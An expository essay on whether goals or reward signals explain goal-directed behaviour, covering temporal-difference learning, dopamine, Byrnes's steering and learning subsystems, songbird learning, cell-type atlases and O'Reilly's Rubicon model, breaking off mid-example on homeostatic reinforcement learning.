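# Goals and reward signals as explanations of goal-directed behaviour in brains and artificial agents

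## What has to be explained: goals, rewards and the brain systems involved

Behaviour is goal-directed when a person or animal produces it to bring about an outcome it represents in advance. For example, a hungry woman with an empty kitchen remembers that the bakery often shuts early, so she chooses the supermarket, picks up her keys and a bag, and walks for twenty minutes. Nothing on the way feeds her, so only the meal she expects to eat later can explain the walk.

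One explanation of the trip is that she represents eating as a goal and chooses the route, the bag and the shop as means to it. Another is that food has relieved her hunger thousands of times before, and each time signals in her brain strengthened whatever had led up to it, including the practice of thinking ahead about shops. On this reward-history account, she does have a plan, but reward produced it and may still determine which plans attract her. Psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree about how the two explanations fit together and whether either is enough without the other.

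Behaviour that looks planned is weak evidence that an animal represents a goal. *What can associative learning do for planning?* describes simulations of two published experiments on planning, one with orangutans and bonobos and one with ravens. In the simulated learner, every situation has a primary value fixed by the genes, and experience adds expectations about the value of later situations. The learner has no separate faculty of foresight, yet the simulations reproduced the main patterns in both experiments. Associative learning therefore can't yet be ruled out as the source of these results, although a model that can produce a behaviour need not be what produced it in a raven. Researchers needed clearer terms first, and then more precise tests.

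### Reward, value, goal and drive

"Reward" is the most confusing of these terms because researchers use it for different things. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, uses it for objects that induce learning, approach, choices and emotions, so the bread itself would be the reward. *Putting desire on a budget*, a paper on dopamine and energy use, acknowledges that the term is ambiguous and uses it to mean positive information about outcomes. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with agents that learn by trial and error, a reward is an outcome that a learning system treats as good in itself, or the number that represents that outcome.

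The reward signal is the physical or computed quantity that indicates to the learner how good the present moment is. It is distinct from the rewarding object, such as bread, and from the pleasure of eating it. In a computer program, the signal may be a single variable. A brain is unlikely to have one master signal of this sort, and the symbol *r* in the equations probably summarises the activity of many systems that assess sensations and bodily states.

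Value is the learned estimate of the future reward from a state, an action or a plan. The street outside a supermarket gives no reward, but it can have a high value for a hungry person because food usually follows.

A goal is a representation of a desired outcome that guides the choice of action. The psychologists Austin and Vancouver similarly define goals as "internal representations of desired states", and *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, starts from their definition. Austin and Vancouver allow that a person may pursue a goal without being aware of it, so the woman can have dinner as her goal without picturing it or feeling that she is striving for it.

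A base drive is a built-in source of evaluation that the agent did not learn from some other evaluation. Hunger and pain are the usual examples. This distinction between built-in and learned evaluation follows an older one between primary rewards such as food and water, which satisfy bodily needs, and secondary rewards such as money, which become valuable by association with primary ones. According to *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025), these two categories are incomplete because people can adopt an abstract goal on the spot and begin to treat outcomes as successes or failures relative to it. For example, someone who has decided to finish a crossword is pleased by a word that fits, and it is not obvious which primary reward that pleasure derives from.

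### Two criteria for goal-directed action

Experimenters call an action goal-directed when it reflects knowledge of its effects and the agent wants the outcome at the moment of choice (reviewed in Dolan and Dayan, 2013, *Goals and Habits in the Brain*). Heyes and Dickinson, two psychologists of animal learning, named these two conditions the belief criterion and the desire criterion.

An experimenter tests for knowledge of consequences by breaking the link between action and outcome. If the supermarket began leaving groceries at every door in the street, whether or not anyone had visited the shop, and the woman still walked there for food, knowledge of what the walk achieves could hardly be what moved her. To test for desire, the experimenter makes the outcome less wanted and watches whether the action declines at once, a procedure known as outcome devaluation. For example, the woman could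 be given a large dinner just before she left for the shop. The book chapter *Actions and Habits* (2018) adds that the change in wanting has to work through the link between action and outcome. If a full stomach merely made her too drowsy to walk anywhere, her staying at home would not show that a desire for food had driven her walks.

A habit is an action that a situation triggers because the action was rewarded there before, regardless of how much the person values its outcome now. For example, someone may turn left at a crossing because she always does, even on a day when she meant to go to the chemist's on the right.

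Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, argue that an action can fail the tests for goal-directed behaviour without being a habit. Classifying every such action as a habit, they object, treats the absence of a difference between two groups of animals as a positive finding. An animal may keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants because it is confused, has forgotten which lever gives which food, or cannot combine what it believes with what it desires. Its goal-directed system would then be working badly, and habit need not be involved. This objection seems right, and it is especially relevant to patients and to animals with brain damage.

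Researchers can also disagree about what meeting the criteria shows. Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo (2014), in *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, require the agent to use internal representations of desired outcomes to select and regulate its behaviour. Dolan and Dayan's version requires only that an outcome's present desirability affect what the agent does. An experimenter can observe this effect on behaviour but has to infer the representation from it.

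### Planning

Planning, which the technical literature calls model-based control, means choosing an action by using a learned model of the world to predict the consequences of each option. Suppose a meal is worth 10 to the woman while she is hungry, and each minute of walking subtracts 0.2. The supermarket is twenty minutes away and certain to be open, so the trip is worth 10 − 4 = 6. The bakery is five minutes away but open only half the time, so that trip is worth 5 − 1 = 4, and she chooses the supermarket. If the neighbour then feeds her, a further meal is worth only 1. The supermarket trip is now worth 1 − 4 = −3 and the bakery trip 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so she stays at home, which has a value of 0. She can make this decision without first making a disappointing trip, because she only has to change the value of the meal and recalculate.

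That flexibility requires a lot of memory, because the number of possible futures grows with every further step. Dolan and Dayan point out that the demands soon become unrealistic. The calculation also takes the values 10 and 1 as given, since a model of the town contains streets and opening hours but not what makes a meal worth having.

### Learning values from prediction errors

The alternative to working out the future is to store a summary of the past. The best-known way to do so is temporal difference learning, an algorithm that corrects each value estimate at every step by a reward prediction error, the difference between what the learner received (new expectations included) and what it expected. In symbols:

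δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here *r* is the reward received in moving from the present state to the next, *V* is the estimated value of a state, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The learner then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new evidence. The review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* gives the rule for this update, which replaces V(now) with V(now) + αδ, where α (alpha) is the learning rate.

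Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and one unit of juice always follows. The learning rate is 0.5 and γ is 1. Nothing comes after the juice, so V(next) is 0 when the juice arrives. The learner does not yet associate the light with juice, so the light starts with a value of 0.

| Trial | Value of the light before | Error at the juice | Value of the light after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
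| 2 | 0.5 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 + 0 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.875 |

The error at the juice halves on every trial as the value of the light rises towards 1, and a new error appears at the light. The learner cannot predict when the light will come on, so the waiting period before it keeps a value of about 0, and the error at the light is 0 + V(light) − 0. This is 0 on the first trial, 0.5 on the second and 0.75 on the third, so the error shifts from the juice to the light over repeated trials. If the experimenter withholds the juice on the third trial, the error when it was due is 0 + 0 − 0.75 = −0.75, and the value of the light drops to 0.375. The firing of dopamine neurons resembles this error in several respects, as *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* describes.

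The stored value of 0.75 does not record that the reward was juice or that the animal was thirsty when it drank. O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli conclude in *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making* that a controller relying on such values will not respond to a sudden change in what an outcome is worth, and that this insensitivity is also characteristic of habits. Researchers therefore commonly associate habits with control by stored values, called model-free control, and goal-directed action with planning.

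The pairing has limits, because it depends on what the learner counts as part of its state. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, notes that a modeller can treat hunger as part of the agent's environment rather than part of the agent. A learner that had visited the shop both hungry and full, and had stored a separate value for each case, would then adjust to a heavy dinner at once, without planning.

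People also seem to mix the two methods. In an experiment by Daw and colleagues that Dolan and Dayan review, each first choice usually led to one second-stage state and occasionally to another. People then made a second choice, which might be rewarded. When a reward follows an unusual transition, a learner with stored values tends to repeat the first choice because it was followed by reward, while a planner tends to switch because the other option is more likely to lead back to the rewarded state. A blend of the two methods fitted people's choices best, though Balleine and Dezfouli question the experimenters' assumptions about what people learn in such tasks.

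### The brain systems involved

The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. Its front portion, the prefrontal cortex, contributes to planning and holding information in mind. The orbitofrontal cortex is the part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eye sockets, and researchers have recorded signals there that track how much an outcome is worth. They have also found value signals in many other places, including the striatum and the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe.

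The striatum lies beneath the cortex and is the main input structure of the basal ganglia, a group of structures that help to select actions. *Reward functions of the basal ganglia* (Schultz, 2016) divides it into the caudate nucleus, the putamen and the nucleus accumbens. The striatum receives connections from nearly all of the cortex and sends output back to the frontal cortex through other structures, forming a loop.

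Dopamine neurons sit in two clusters in the midbrain, the substantia nigra and the ventral tegmental area. There are few of them, but each branches widely, which suits a signal that has to reach many places at once. A single dopamine neuron in a rat makes roughly 500,000 contacts with other neurons, most densely in the striatum, where dopamine influences which incoming connections grow stronger.

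The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, monitors and regulates bodily conditions such as energy supply, water balance and temperature. Verschure and colleagues place the central representation of needs and drives there. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord and contains the circuits for many reflexes. Its top part is the midbrain, so the midbrain dopamine neurons are also in the brainstem.

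Planning and habit do not divide between the cortex and the structures beneath it. In the rat experiments that Dolan and Dayan review, goal-directed action depends on one region of the prefrontal cortex and the inner part of the upper striatum, while habit depends on a neighbouring prefrontal region and the outer part. The striatum is subcortical, yet it learns throughout life, so the common description of a clever cortex competing with primitive machinery underneath is only roughly right. Verschure and colleagues deny that the brain has any single "goal nucleus", and nothing in the anatomy suggests otherwise.

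### Training, guidance and the origin of goals

People often go wrong in arguments about goals and rewards because they confuse three questions: what trains behaviour, what guides it now, and what makes a state count as a goal.

*Putting desire on a budget* discusses two views of what dopamine does. On the first, dopamine changes connections in the striatum after a good outcome, and so affects what an animal learns. On the second, it changes how strongly the animal acts on values it has already learned. The paper combines the two in a single hypothesis, and both may well be right. But if rats stop working for food after losing dopamine, that result alone does not show which of the two functions has failed.

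Similarly, the woman on her way to the supermarket may have learned every step of her planning through the rewards of past meals, even if getting reward is no part of her goal today. If a mental picture of dinner is guiding her now, she may still have acquired that picture through reward.

Explaining what makes dinner a goal is harder. In AI research, the engineer normally supplies the reward function, the rule that says how much each outcome is worth. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that biological theories instead use setpoints, the levels of things like blood sugar that a body defends, and leave the setpoints to be explained by evolution. In Gershman's formal treatment, the agent selects a goal, and the goal fixes the reward, which is 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 everywhere else. This reverses the usual order of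 explanation, but we still need to explain why the agent selected this goal and not another.

Verschure and colleagues hold that abstract goals, such as having dinner in a particular restaurant or becoming an expert on Byzantine culture, grow out of bodily needs. It is easy to imagine how hunger could lead to the first goal, but not how a bodily need could lead to the second. A theory that traces all goals to built-in drives has to explain how that happens.

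## The view that subcortical reward trains and steers cortical planning

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has given the most detailed account of how built-in drives could lead to plans and goals. He divides the brain by how each part gets its abilities. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), the third part of his online series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he assigns the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum to a learning subsystem, whose output is useless to the animal at first and becomes useful only through experience. The steering subsystem is essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits follow rules that evolved and are encoded in the genome. An earlier part of the series, *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, puts over 90% of the human brain in the learning subsystem. Byrnes offers this figure as a hypothesis, and it depends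 on whether he has classified each region correctly.

The steering subsystem controls some behaviour directly. Mice, for example, seem to have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird, and makes them run. But the steering subsystem also sends the signals that train the learning subsystem, and this is the function that matters for goals. The cortex learns in roughly similar ways in squirrels and humans, yet squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to win others' respect. Byrnes attributes this difference to their brainstems, which reward different things, much as a single learning algorithm can master chess or Go depending on which game it is rewarded for winning.

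### From a thought to its evaluation

The loop begins when the cortex produces a thought. Byrnes uses "thought" for whatever the cortex is doing at a given moment, so a memory, a perception and a plan to stand up all count. The senses and a person's knowledge of the world limit which thoughts are possible. The hungry woman with the empty kitchen can imagine a loaf on the shelf, but she can't make herself see one. Within these limits the cortex can produce different thoughts, and the rest of the loop determines which ones last.

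Next, a set of learned predictors, which Byrnes calls thought assessors, evaluates the thought. He places most of them in the striatum and neighbouring structures, including part of the amygdala, and guesses that there are hundreds or thousands. Each assessor forecasts one signal of the steering subsystem, which might be for salivation, crying or the release of the stress hormone cortisol. The most important assessor forecasts valence, Byrnes's name for the brain's overall evaluation of a thought as good or bad. He calls the full set of forecasts a scorecard. People's thoughts differ enormously, but the scorecard has the same entries in everyone, so innate circuits can use it.

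The steering subsystem then combines the scorecard with its own information about pain, taste, hunger and so on to produce the actual valence. Its circuits override the forecast if they have evidence either way; otherwise, the actual valence is a copy of the forecast. While the woman is walking to the supermarket she has tasted nothing, so her positive forecast becomes the actual valence and keeps her going. Once she is eating, signals from her mouth and stomach determine the valence instead. Byrnes doubts that real brains switch so cleanly and expects a weighted average of the two. Valence is therefore a reward signal during an override and an estimate of value at other times, two things that textbooks treat separately.

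A thought with positive valence persists, brings up related thoughts and can move the muscles, while one with negative valence gives way to another thought. The woman can therefore compare the bakery with the supermarket by thinking of one and then the other. Byrnes argues that she could hardly hold both thoughts at once, because each is a pattern of activity across much of the cortex and the two patterns need the same neurons. He cites recordings from rats at a fork in a maze, in which activity in the hippocampus represented first one route and then the other.

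Finally, the assessors learn from their errors. Each forecast moves part of the way towards a target, much as values do in temporal difference learning. During an override, the target is the innate circuits' evaluation. Otherwise, it is the assessor's own forecast a fraction of a second later. Temporal difference learning adds the present reward to the later estimate, whereas Byrnes's circuit switches between the two.

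Suppose a stubbed toe hurts at −1 per second, for 20 seconds on one occasion and 40 on another. If we ignore discounting, adding gives −20 and −40, so the second accident should seem twice as bad. Switching gives −1 for both. Byrnes thinks switching fits human memory better, since a few minutes later he would not remember which toe had hurt longer. He does not insist on it, and a more complicated reward function could make the two versions behave alike.

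### From the first bite of cake to an order for next week

Byrnes's main example is a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake. He imagines that he first tasted it two years ago and has wanted another slice ever since.

As the first forkful approached his mouth, his assessors forecast something mildly pleasant. The taste signal then went to both the cortex and the brainstem. The taste area of the cortex added the flavour to his knowledge of the world, while innate circuits in the brainstem responded with salivation, hormones and a strongly positive valence. If the forecast was 2, the actual valence was 8 and the learning rate is 0.5, the new forecast is 2 + 0.5 × (8 − 2) = 5. A second slice just as good would raise it to 6.5.

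After that bite, he responds differently to the thought of eating this cake. The cortical neurons active during that thought send input to the valence assessor, and the error has strengthened their influence on it. His innate reaction to the taste has produced a learned reaction to the thought, which he can have anywhere. Byrnes adds that even if the eater had believed all along that the cake would be delicious, this would not have raised the forecast much, because the steering subsystem trains the assessors and a person cannot adjust them at will.

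It is less obvious how one bite of cake could motivate a telephone call to the bakery a week or a month before the next bite. Temporal difference learning usually carries value backwards one step at a time. If a step lasts 0.3 seconds, a month contains more than eight million steps, so value would need far more repetitions to reach the call than anyone has had. Byrnes answers that some thoughts last much longer than a step. The idea "I'm getting that cake" is active during the call and again at the table, so whatever the assessor learned about the idea while the cake was being eaten applies immediately to the call.

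He then needs to explain why the idea leads to action and not just to daydreaming. He suggests that the assessors learn a general pattern early in life, which is that idle thoughts about something sometimes lead to plans for getting it, and firm plans often lead to getting it. A workable plan to get the cake therefore has a higher valence than a daydream about it, and a decision to ring the bakery has a higher valence still. Because better thoughts displace worse ones, he tends to move from daydreaming to planning and then to ringing the bakery.

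One difficulty for this view is that a vivid daydream may bring the eating of cake to mind far more strongly than a trip to the cash machine does, although only the trip brings the cake any closer. Byrnes replies that people can tell their plans from their fantasies, so some signal in the cortex must distinguish them, and the assessors can learn to use it. That is reasonable, but he does not say what the signal is, and he admits that he has no rigorous model of this stage. The gap is important because planning has to happen at this stage.

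His bodily state can affect whether he orders. If he feels sick on the day he means to call, an assessor forecasts that the call will lead to eating, and the steering subsystem combines this forecast with his nausea. If the call would otherwise have a valence of 3 and the nausea lowers it by 2, he rings the bakery without enthusiasm. If the nausea lowers it by 4, the valence is −1 and another thought replaces the thought of ringing. He might then think of himself as someone who plans sensibly, find that thought attractive, and ring after all.

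Byrnes's theory thus includes goals in the ordinary sense. The man in the example represents a slice of cake, wants it and chooses how to get it. Reward explains why he came to want cake in particular, and the innate circuits for taste explain why eating it was rewarding. But Byrnes picked cake because the link from drive to goal is unusually direct. He says nobody knows which innate circuits produce his occasional wish to do a silly dance in front of a mirror, and the same is true of someone's wish to become an expert on Byzantine culture.

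### Shame before a colleague

Adam Marblestone, who proposed in 2016 that evolution had given the brain many specialised training signals, discusses a harder case in the magazine Asterisk. If he makes a mistake in front of a scientist whose work he admires, he will almost certainly feel ashamed, and shame is a powerful motive. If the steering subsystem produces this shame, something must trigger it, but the hypothalamus and brainstem contain no representation of a scientist, let alone one whose work he admires.

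Evolution could not have solved this by wiring a shame circuit to the neurons that represent colleagues, because which neurons those are depends on what a person has learned. The same problem arises even for a mouse's response to a bird. The visual cortex may well learn to recognise expanding dark shapes, but the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will do so. According to Byrnes, this is why the brainstem has its own visual system, the superior colliculus, and why taste and smell also reach the two subsystems separately.

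However, no innate detector could recognise a colleague, so the theory needs the assessors. The steering subsystem only has to produce the right reaction to a simple cue, and an assessor learns which thoughts tend to come before that reaction. Suppose an angry voice triggers something like shame in a small child. An assessor that forecasts this reaction would learn to respond to being caught, then to the thought of being caught, and years later to a raised eyebrow at a conference. If the steering subsystem has no contrary evidence, it produces the reaction the assessor forecast, and the adult feels ashamed without hearing an angry voice.

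Byrnes gives a similar but more detailed account of laughter. He proposes that innate circuits trigger laughter in response to signs of slight danger without signs of a serious threat, as in tickling or peekaboo. Marblestone reports that researchers have found such circuits in rats by tickling them. As a child learns subtler forms of threat and safety, the assessor for laughter can also learn to respond to these, and eventually to jokes.

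A computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), which Marblestone also describes, makes this kind of bootstrapping more believable. The model starts with a crude innate detector for one object making another move. It uses the events it detects to learn what hands look like, and then uses hands, together with an innate face detector, to learn to work out where people are looking. So a simple teaching signal can train a sophisticated concept. But the model is about vision, and no one has shown which innate cues first trigger shame or how the reaction spreads from those cues to thoughts about colleagues.

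### The songbird's internal standard

Songbirds provide better evidence that a reward signal can depend on something the animal has learned. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises it thousands of times. According to Marblestone, dopamine neurons in the bird's brain respond according to whether a note comes out closer to the tutor's version or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, and the bird performs the song as it has learned it so far.

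Nothing in a songbird's surroundings rewards a good note, so its brain has to compare the sound with its memory of the tutor's song and convert the result into a signal that trains the next attempt. Byrnes's theory requires that brains can do this, and songbirds' brains evidently can. He thinks the bird first forms something like an assessor of how well its song matches the tutor's, then uses it to train its singing. He attributes the bird's attempts to copy the tutor to an innate drive.

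The recordings do not show whether a thought assessor makes the comparison, and the case also supports the rival view that goals determine what counts as reward. The stored song represents a result the bird is trying to produce, and it determines which notes count as good. A bird with a different tutor would get the same dopamine response from different notes. Byrnes can reply that the drive to copy is innate even though the standard is learned. This seems correct, but it means that experience can determine the standard almost entirely, even when the drive is innate.

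### What the cell types suggest

If the steering subsystem contains many specific innate rules, its circuits should be more varied than those of a general-purpose learner. Chen and Macosko argue in a February 2026 preprint, *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, that the new atlases of the mouse brain show this greater variety.

To make these atlases, researchers measure which genes are active in each of millions of cells, group the cells by their gene activity, and map the groups back to their places in the brain. They found thousands of cell types across the whole brain, with the greatest diversity in the brainstem, the hypothalamus and thalamus, and the pallidum, a group of structures deep in the forebrain. Neuroscientists had long expected the greatest diversity in the cortex, where one prominent estimate was as many as 1,000 types. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons,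 but their subregions, like those of the striatum and hippocampus, largely repeat the same types with modest local variation.

Chen and Macosko plotted the number of cell types in each region against the number of neurons there, and describe the relationship as a power law:

number of types = c × (number of neurons)ᵏ

The constant c sets the overall level, and the exponent k determines how fast the number of types grows as regions get larger. Types increase more slowly than neurons in the learning subsystem, where k is below 1, and faster than neurons in the steering subsystem, where k is above 1. With illustrative values of k = 0.2 for one group of regions and k = 1.2 for another, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types in the first group and about 16 times as many in the second.

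They attribute this to a difference in how the two subsystems grow. A learning system can store more if it has more copies of the same units, just as engineers can enlarge an artificial neural network without adding new kinds of component. The human lineage roughly doubled the size of its cortex relative to the chimpanzee's in six million years, apparently by producing more of the existing cell types. Innate functions cannot grow this way because each has its own requirements. Swallowing, for example, involves dozens of muscles in a precise sequence, which must be coordinated with breathing so that food does not enter the airway.

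These data are good evidence that evolution built a lot of specific machinery below the cortex, but much weaker evidence that this machinery provides reward. Swallowing, for example, is a complicated innate function that need not evaluate anything. The retina has dozens of cell types in precise circuits, but it processes images and has no drives. The thalamus is also among the most diverse regions, but Chen and Macosko include it in neither subsystem. Cortical circuits could still produce evaluations of their own despite having few cell types, because neurons of the same type can do very different things depending on their connections. Chen and Macosko make the same point about connections when they explain how similar patches of cortex can support vision in one place and language in another.

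The preprint's interpretation of the atlas data is also not an independent assessment of Byrnes's theory, since Chen and Macosko thank him for the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing. The data themselves are independent of him.

Experiments that stimulate particular cells are more informative about function. Researchers have produced thirst, itch, nausea and an urgent need for air in rodents by activating specific groups of cells in regions that Chen and Macosko assign to the steering subsystem. Chen and Macosko also cite cases in which electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus made people feel despair or shame. Marblestone adds work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard on the hypothalamic circuits that make isolation unpleasant for a mouse and drive it to seek company. These results support the claim that some social motives depend on innate circuits,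 but they do not show that every motive does.

### Is this the triune brain again?

This view will remind many neuroscientists of the triune brain, a theory they have already rejected. Paul MacLean developed it in the 1960s and 1970s, and Carl Sagan helped to popularise it. According to the theory, evolution added a limbic system to a reptilian brain and then added the neocortex on top, with instinct in the lowest layer and reason in the highest. This history is wrong, because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three layers.

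Byrnes accepts this criticism of MacLean and admits that his own division looks similar, but he replies that neither of his subsystems is newer than the other. Early vertebrates had a simple learner and a simple steering system, and both became more elaborate. Fruit flies also have a learning centre, the mushroom body, alongside a separate pathway for innate responses to smells. Byrnes also groups the striatum with the cortex, because both learn, whereas MacLean grouped the basal ganglia with the brainstem. These replies address the evolutionary objection, but they don't show that Byrnes's account is correct.

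Byrnes thinks that all motives, including compassion and a sense of justice, come ultimately from the steering subsystem. This conflicts with another part of the old picture, the idea that reason and ideals belong to the cortex while crude urges come from below. That part is harder to give up. Jeff Hawkins draws a division similar to Byrnes's and holds that the neocortex has no motives of its own, but Byrnes thinks even he slips back into treating it as the part with the higher aspirations. Byrnes says it would be equally wrong to imagine the steering subsystem as a second agent, because it doesn't understand the world or plan for the future.

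Byrnes argues that a hunger striker's love of political freedom depends on an innate drive, though she may feel that her hunger comes from her body and her love of freedom from her reason. Whatever explanation she gives for caring about freedom, and not about ironing the creases out of banknotes, we can ask why she cares about *that*. In his view, the questions can end only at something that feels good or bad in itself because of an innate drive. He also tries to explain how her ideal can outweigh her hunger. To hold herself to the strike, she has to think about herself, and such thoughts readily bring to mind how she looks to other people, which engages innate social feelings such as pride.

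The regress argument shows that reasons have to stop somewhere, but not that they stop at a drive the hunger striker was born with. Perhaps pride and approval helped her learn to care about freedom, and she now cares about it for its own sake. Byrnes would say that the thought would not last unless the steering subsystem were still endorsing it, but that is a claim about how the brain works, which the regress argument can't establish.

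### Innate structure above, plasticity below

Cortical areas differ, and the genome shapes how they develop and connect. Byrnes can accept this, because by "learning from scratch" he means only that the content is learned. A learner can have an innate architecture, innate learning rules and strong innate tendencies. Artificial networks for image recognition, for example, are often built to look for patterns among neighbouring pixels, but they still have to learn what a cat looks like. Chen and Macosko similarly treat the differences between cortical areas as adjustments to a shared design.

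This reply is fair, but the theory would still be vulnerable if some cortical neurons had a fixed meaning from birth. If a particular cluster always represented faces, for example, innate circuits could connect to it directly, and the assessors would be unnecessary for that concept. Byrnes does not rule this out in principle, though he doubts that any part of the brain works this way. He argues that his broader conclusions would survive, since the rest of the circuit would still need a learning algorithm and signals to train it. They probably would survive for colleagues, whom no fixed cluster could represent, but it is an open question whether they would for faces, voices and other things that mattered throughout human evolution.

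The opposite objection is that the steering subsystem changes during life. Chen and Macosko acknowledge that puberty, body fat and social rank alter the relative strength of innate drives. In their view, these changes are like new settings in a program whose rules stay the same, whereas the cortex gradually acquires new content. For instance, puberty makes potential mates more interesting, but it does not teach the hypothalamus a particular person's name. The distinction is useful if the changes are this limited. A hypothalamic circuit that learned to respond to an arbitrary new cue, with no help from an assessor, would be a counterexample.

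### How much remains untested

Byrnes presents the scheme as his own view, not a consensus among neuroscientists. He has revised the anatomy several times, removing parts he decided were mostly wrong, and he worked through the behaviour of his prediction circuit in his head without simulating it. Marblestone, who is sympathetic, writes that the theory is "far from validated in its details". He thinks testing it properly would probably require very large brain-mapping projects and several years.

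The assessors are the part of this view that most needs direct evidence. Byrnes proposes that dopamine usually carries the signal that trains them, or something closely related to it, but researchers dispute how much of dopamine's activity is a training signal. Fruit flies provide some support. Their dopamine neurons, of which there are about 20 kinds, send output to different compartments of the mushroom body, roughly as one would expect if a brain trained many separate predictors. In mammals, Byrnes cites a study of two small populations of amygdala neurons with different embryonic origins, which found that the two respond in different circumstances and connect to different targets.

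He also predicts that the amygdala contains small groups of neurons whose connections to the steering subsystem are the same in every member of the species, and that each group receives its own training signal from it. The neurons for goosebumps would be in the same place in everyone, but the thoughts that activate them would depend on each person's experience. If researchers blocked the training signal to one group, the animal should keep the triggers it had already learned for that group's reaction but fail to learn new ones.

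## The view that goals decide what counts as reward

According to Byrnes, people have the goals they do because reward signals taught them to find certain thoughts attractive. Rival theories hold that a person first adopts a goal, and whatever brings her closer to it then counts as reward. A runner who finishes a marathon in 3:58 is delighted if she wanted to break four hours, but disappointed if she had aimed for 3:45. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) cites research in which runners' satisfaction depended on the target times they had set themselves.

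Proponents of this view argue that goals also shape what a learner notices and which actions it considers. If two skiers stand at the top of the same slope, one looking for friends and the other about to race, only the racer needs to attend to the slalom gates. In one brain-imaging study, people imagined using objects either to anchor a boat or to start a fire, and activity in several cortical areas reflected how useful each object was for the current purpose, not merely which object it was. So a goal has wide effects once a person has it, but this can't settle whether goals or rewards come first, because a brain trained by reward would also do well to sort objects by their current usefulness.

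### Choosing a goal and then committing to it

The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly has developed a detailed model of how goals could control behaviour. In *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014) object that even theories of planning usually work forwards from the actions available now, which soon becomes unmanageable. Reasoning backwards from a goal is easier because it leaves out everything that doesn't lead to it.

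In this model, a goal links an emotionally important outcome with perceptual signs of progress and a plan of action. A hungry person has a goal once she decides to get a particular meal. Hunger alone is not a goal, since she may ignore it and do something else.

The model's main claim is that people value things differently before and after they commit to a goal. While choosing a goal, they weigh costs and benefits critically. Once they have committed to it, they value things mainly by how much they advance it. A later statement of the theory, Computational Cognitive Neuroscience's *Rubicon*, is named after the river Caesar crossed when he committed himself to an irreversible course. The psychologists Heckhausen and Gollwitzer had used the same name for their own theory in the 1980s.

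In *Rubicon*'s account, the process begins when a person with no active goal notices a cue, such as a bakery sign, that suggests a possible outcome. Several prefrontal regions then estimate how good the outcome would be in her present state, how much effort it would take and how uncertain it is. These regions influence one another until they settle on a combination of outcome and plan. If the combination is good enough, a signal through the basal ganglia and thalamus commits her to it, and the prefrontal cortex keeps it active while she acts.

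She now measures her progress against her original estimates of cost and benefit. According to O'Reilly and colleagues, progress triggers bursts of dopamine, which reinforce the actions that produced it. If progress falls well short of what she expected, she either tries harder or gives up. Giving up brings a dip in dopamine, which she feels as disappointment.

Suppose the hungry woman is halfway to the supermarket. As before, a meal from there is worth 10 and each minute of walking subtracts 0.2, so with ten minutes left, carrying on is worth 8. She passes a café where she could have a meal worth 9 at once. She would go in if she recalculated at every step. But if she is committed to the supermarket, getting closer to it is itself rewarding, and she may hardly consider the café.

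Commitment has a downside for her here, but *Rubicon* gives two reasons why it could be useful in general. People who keep switching between goals finish few of them. Someone who fails after a half-hearted attempt also can't tell whether the plan was bad or they didn't try hard enough, so they learn little from the failure.

The theory can explain some familiar experiences. *When do we experience effort?* describes a writer who spends the first 45 minutes of the morning on emails, a bill and another cup of tea, starts on the manuscript with great effort, and then works on it happily all day. O'Reilly and colleagues mention people who agonise over which task to start, yet play solitaire for hours once they have begun. They admit these examples are anecdotal. The writer's case could simply mean that starting is the unpleasant part of writing.

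The theory's limit on how long an engaged goal can last has also become shorter. In 2014, O'Reilly and colleagues put it at hours or perhaps a few days. *Rubicon* puts it at seconds to minutes and treats longer plans as background context for choosing the next step. Under the later version, a student's engaged goal could be finishing a page of notes or finding a book, but not becoming a lawyer.

### Where an animal's reward function comes from

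Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the environment sends rewards through a separate channel, as when an artificial agent learning a video game receives its score. A person shopping in a supermarket receives no such score. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace reach an animal through its ordinary senses, and it has to work out for itself that they are good. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call this the reward paradox.

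Juechems and Summerfield accept the usual view that innate machinery accounts for needs such as hunger and fatigue. But they doubt that it explains why a hamburger is worth less to someone nervous before an exam, or to a committed vegetarian. As Gershman notes, modellers can treat hunger as part of the agent's environment. Treating a moral conviction that way is odd, however.

They also point out that real rewards accumulate. Points in a game usually vanish once the learner has been credited with them, whereas food stays in the body and money stays in the bank, and both change what a person needs next. Experimenters often hide this by accident, because they usually end a session when a monkey is no longer thirsty enough to work for juice, just as the value of the juice is changing.

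Juechems and Summerfield propose that animals represent their current state and a desired state on several dimensions, and act to reduce the distance between them. On this view, reward is a by-product of the comparison.

### Reward as a fall in distance

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin worked out the mathematics of this idea for bodily needs, in a theory called homeostatic reinforcement learning. The body has a set point, and reward is the fall in distance from it:

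reward = D(before) − D(after)

With a single need, D is the absolute difference between the set point and the present level. Suppose the set point for energy is 100 and a snack adds 10.

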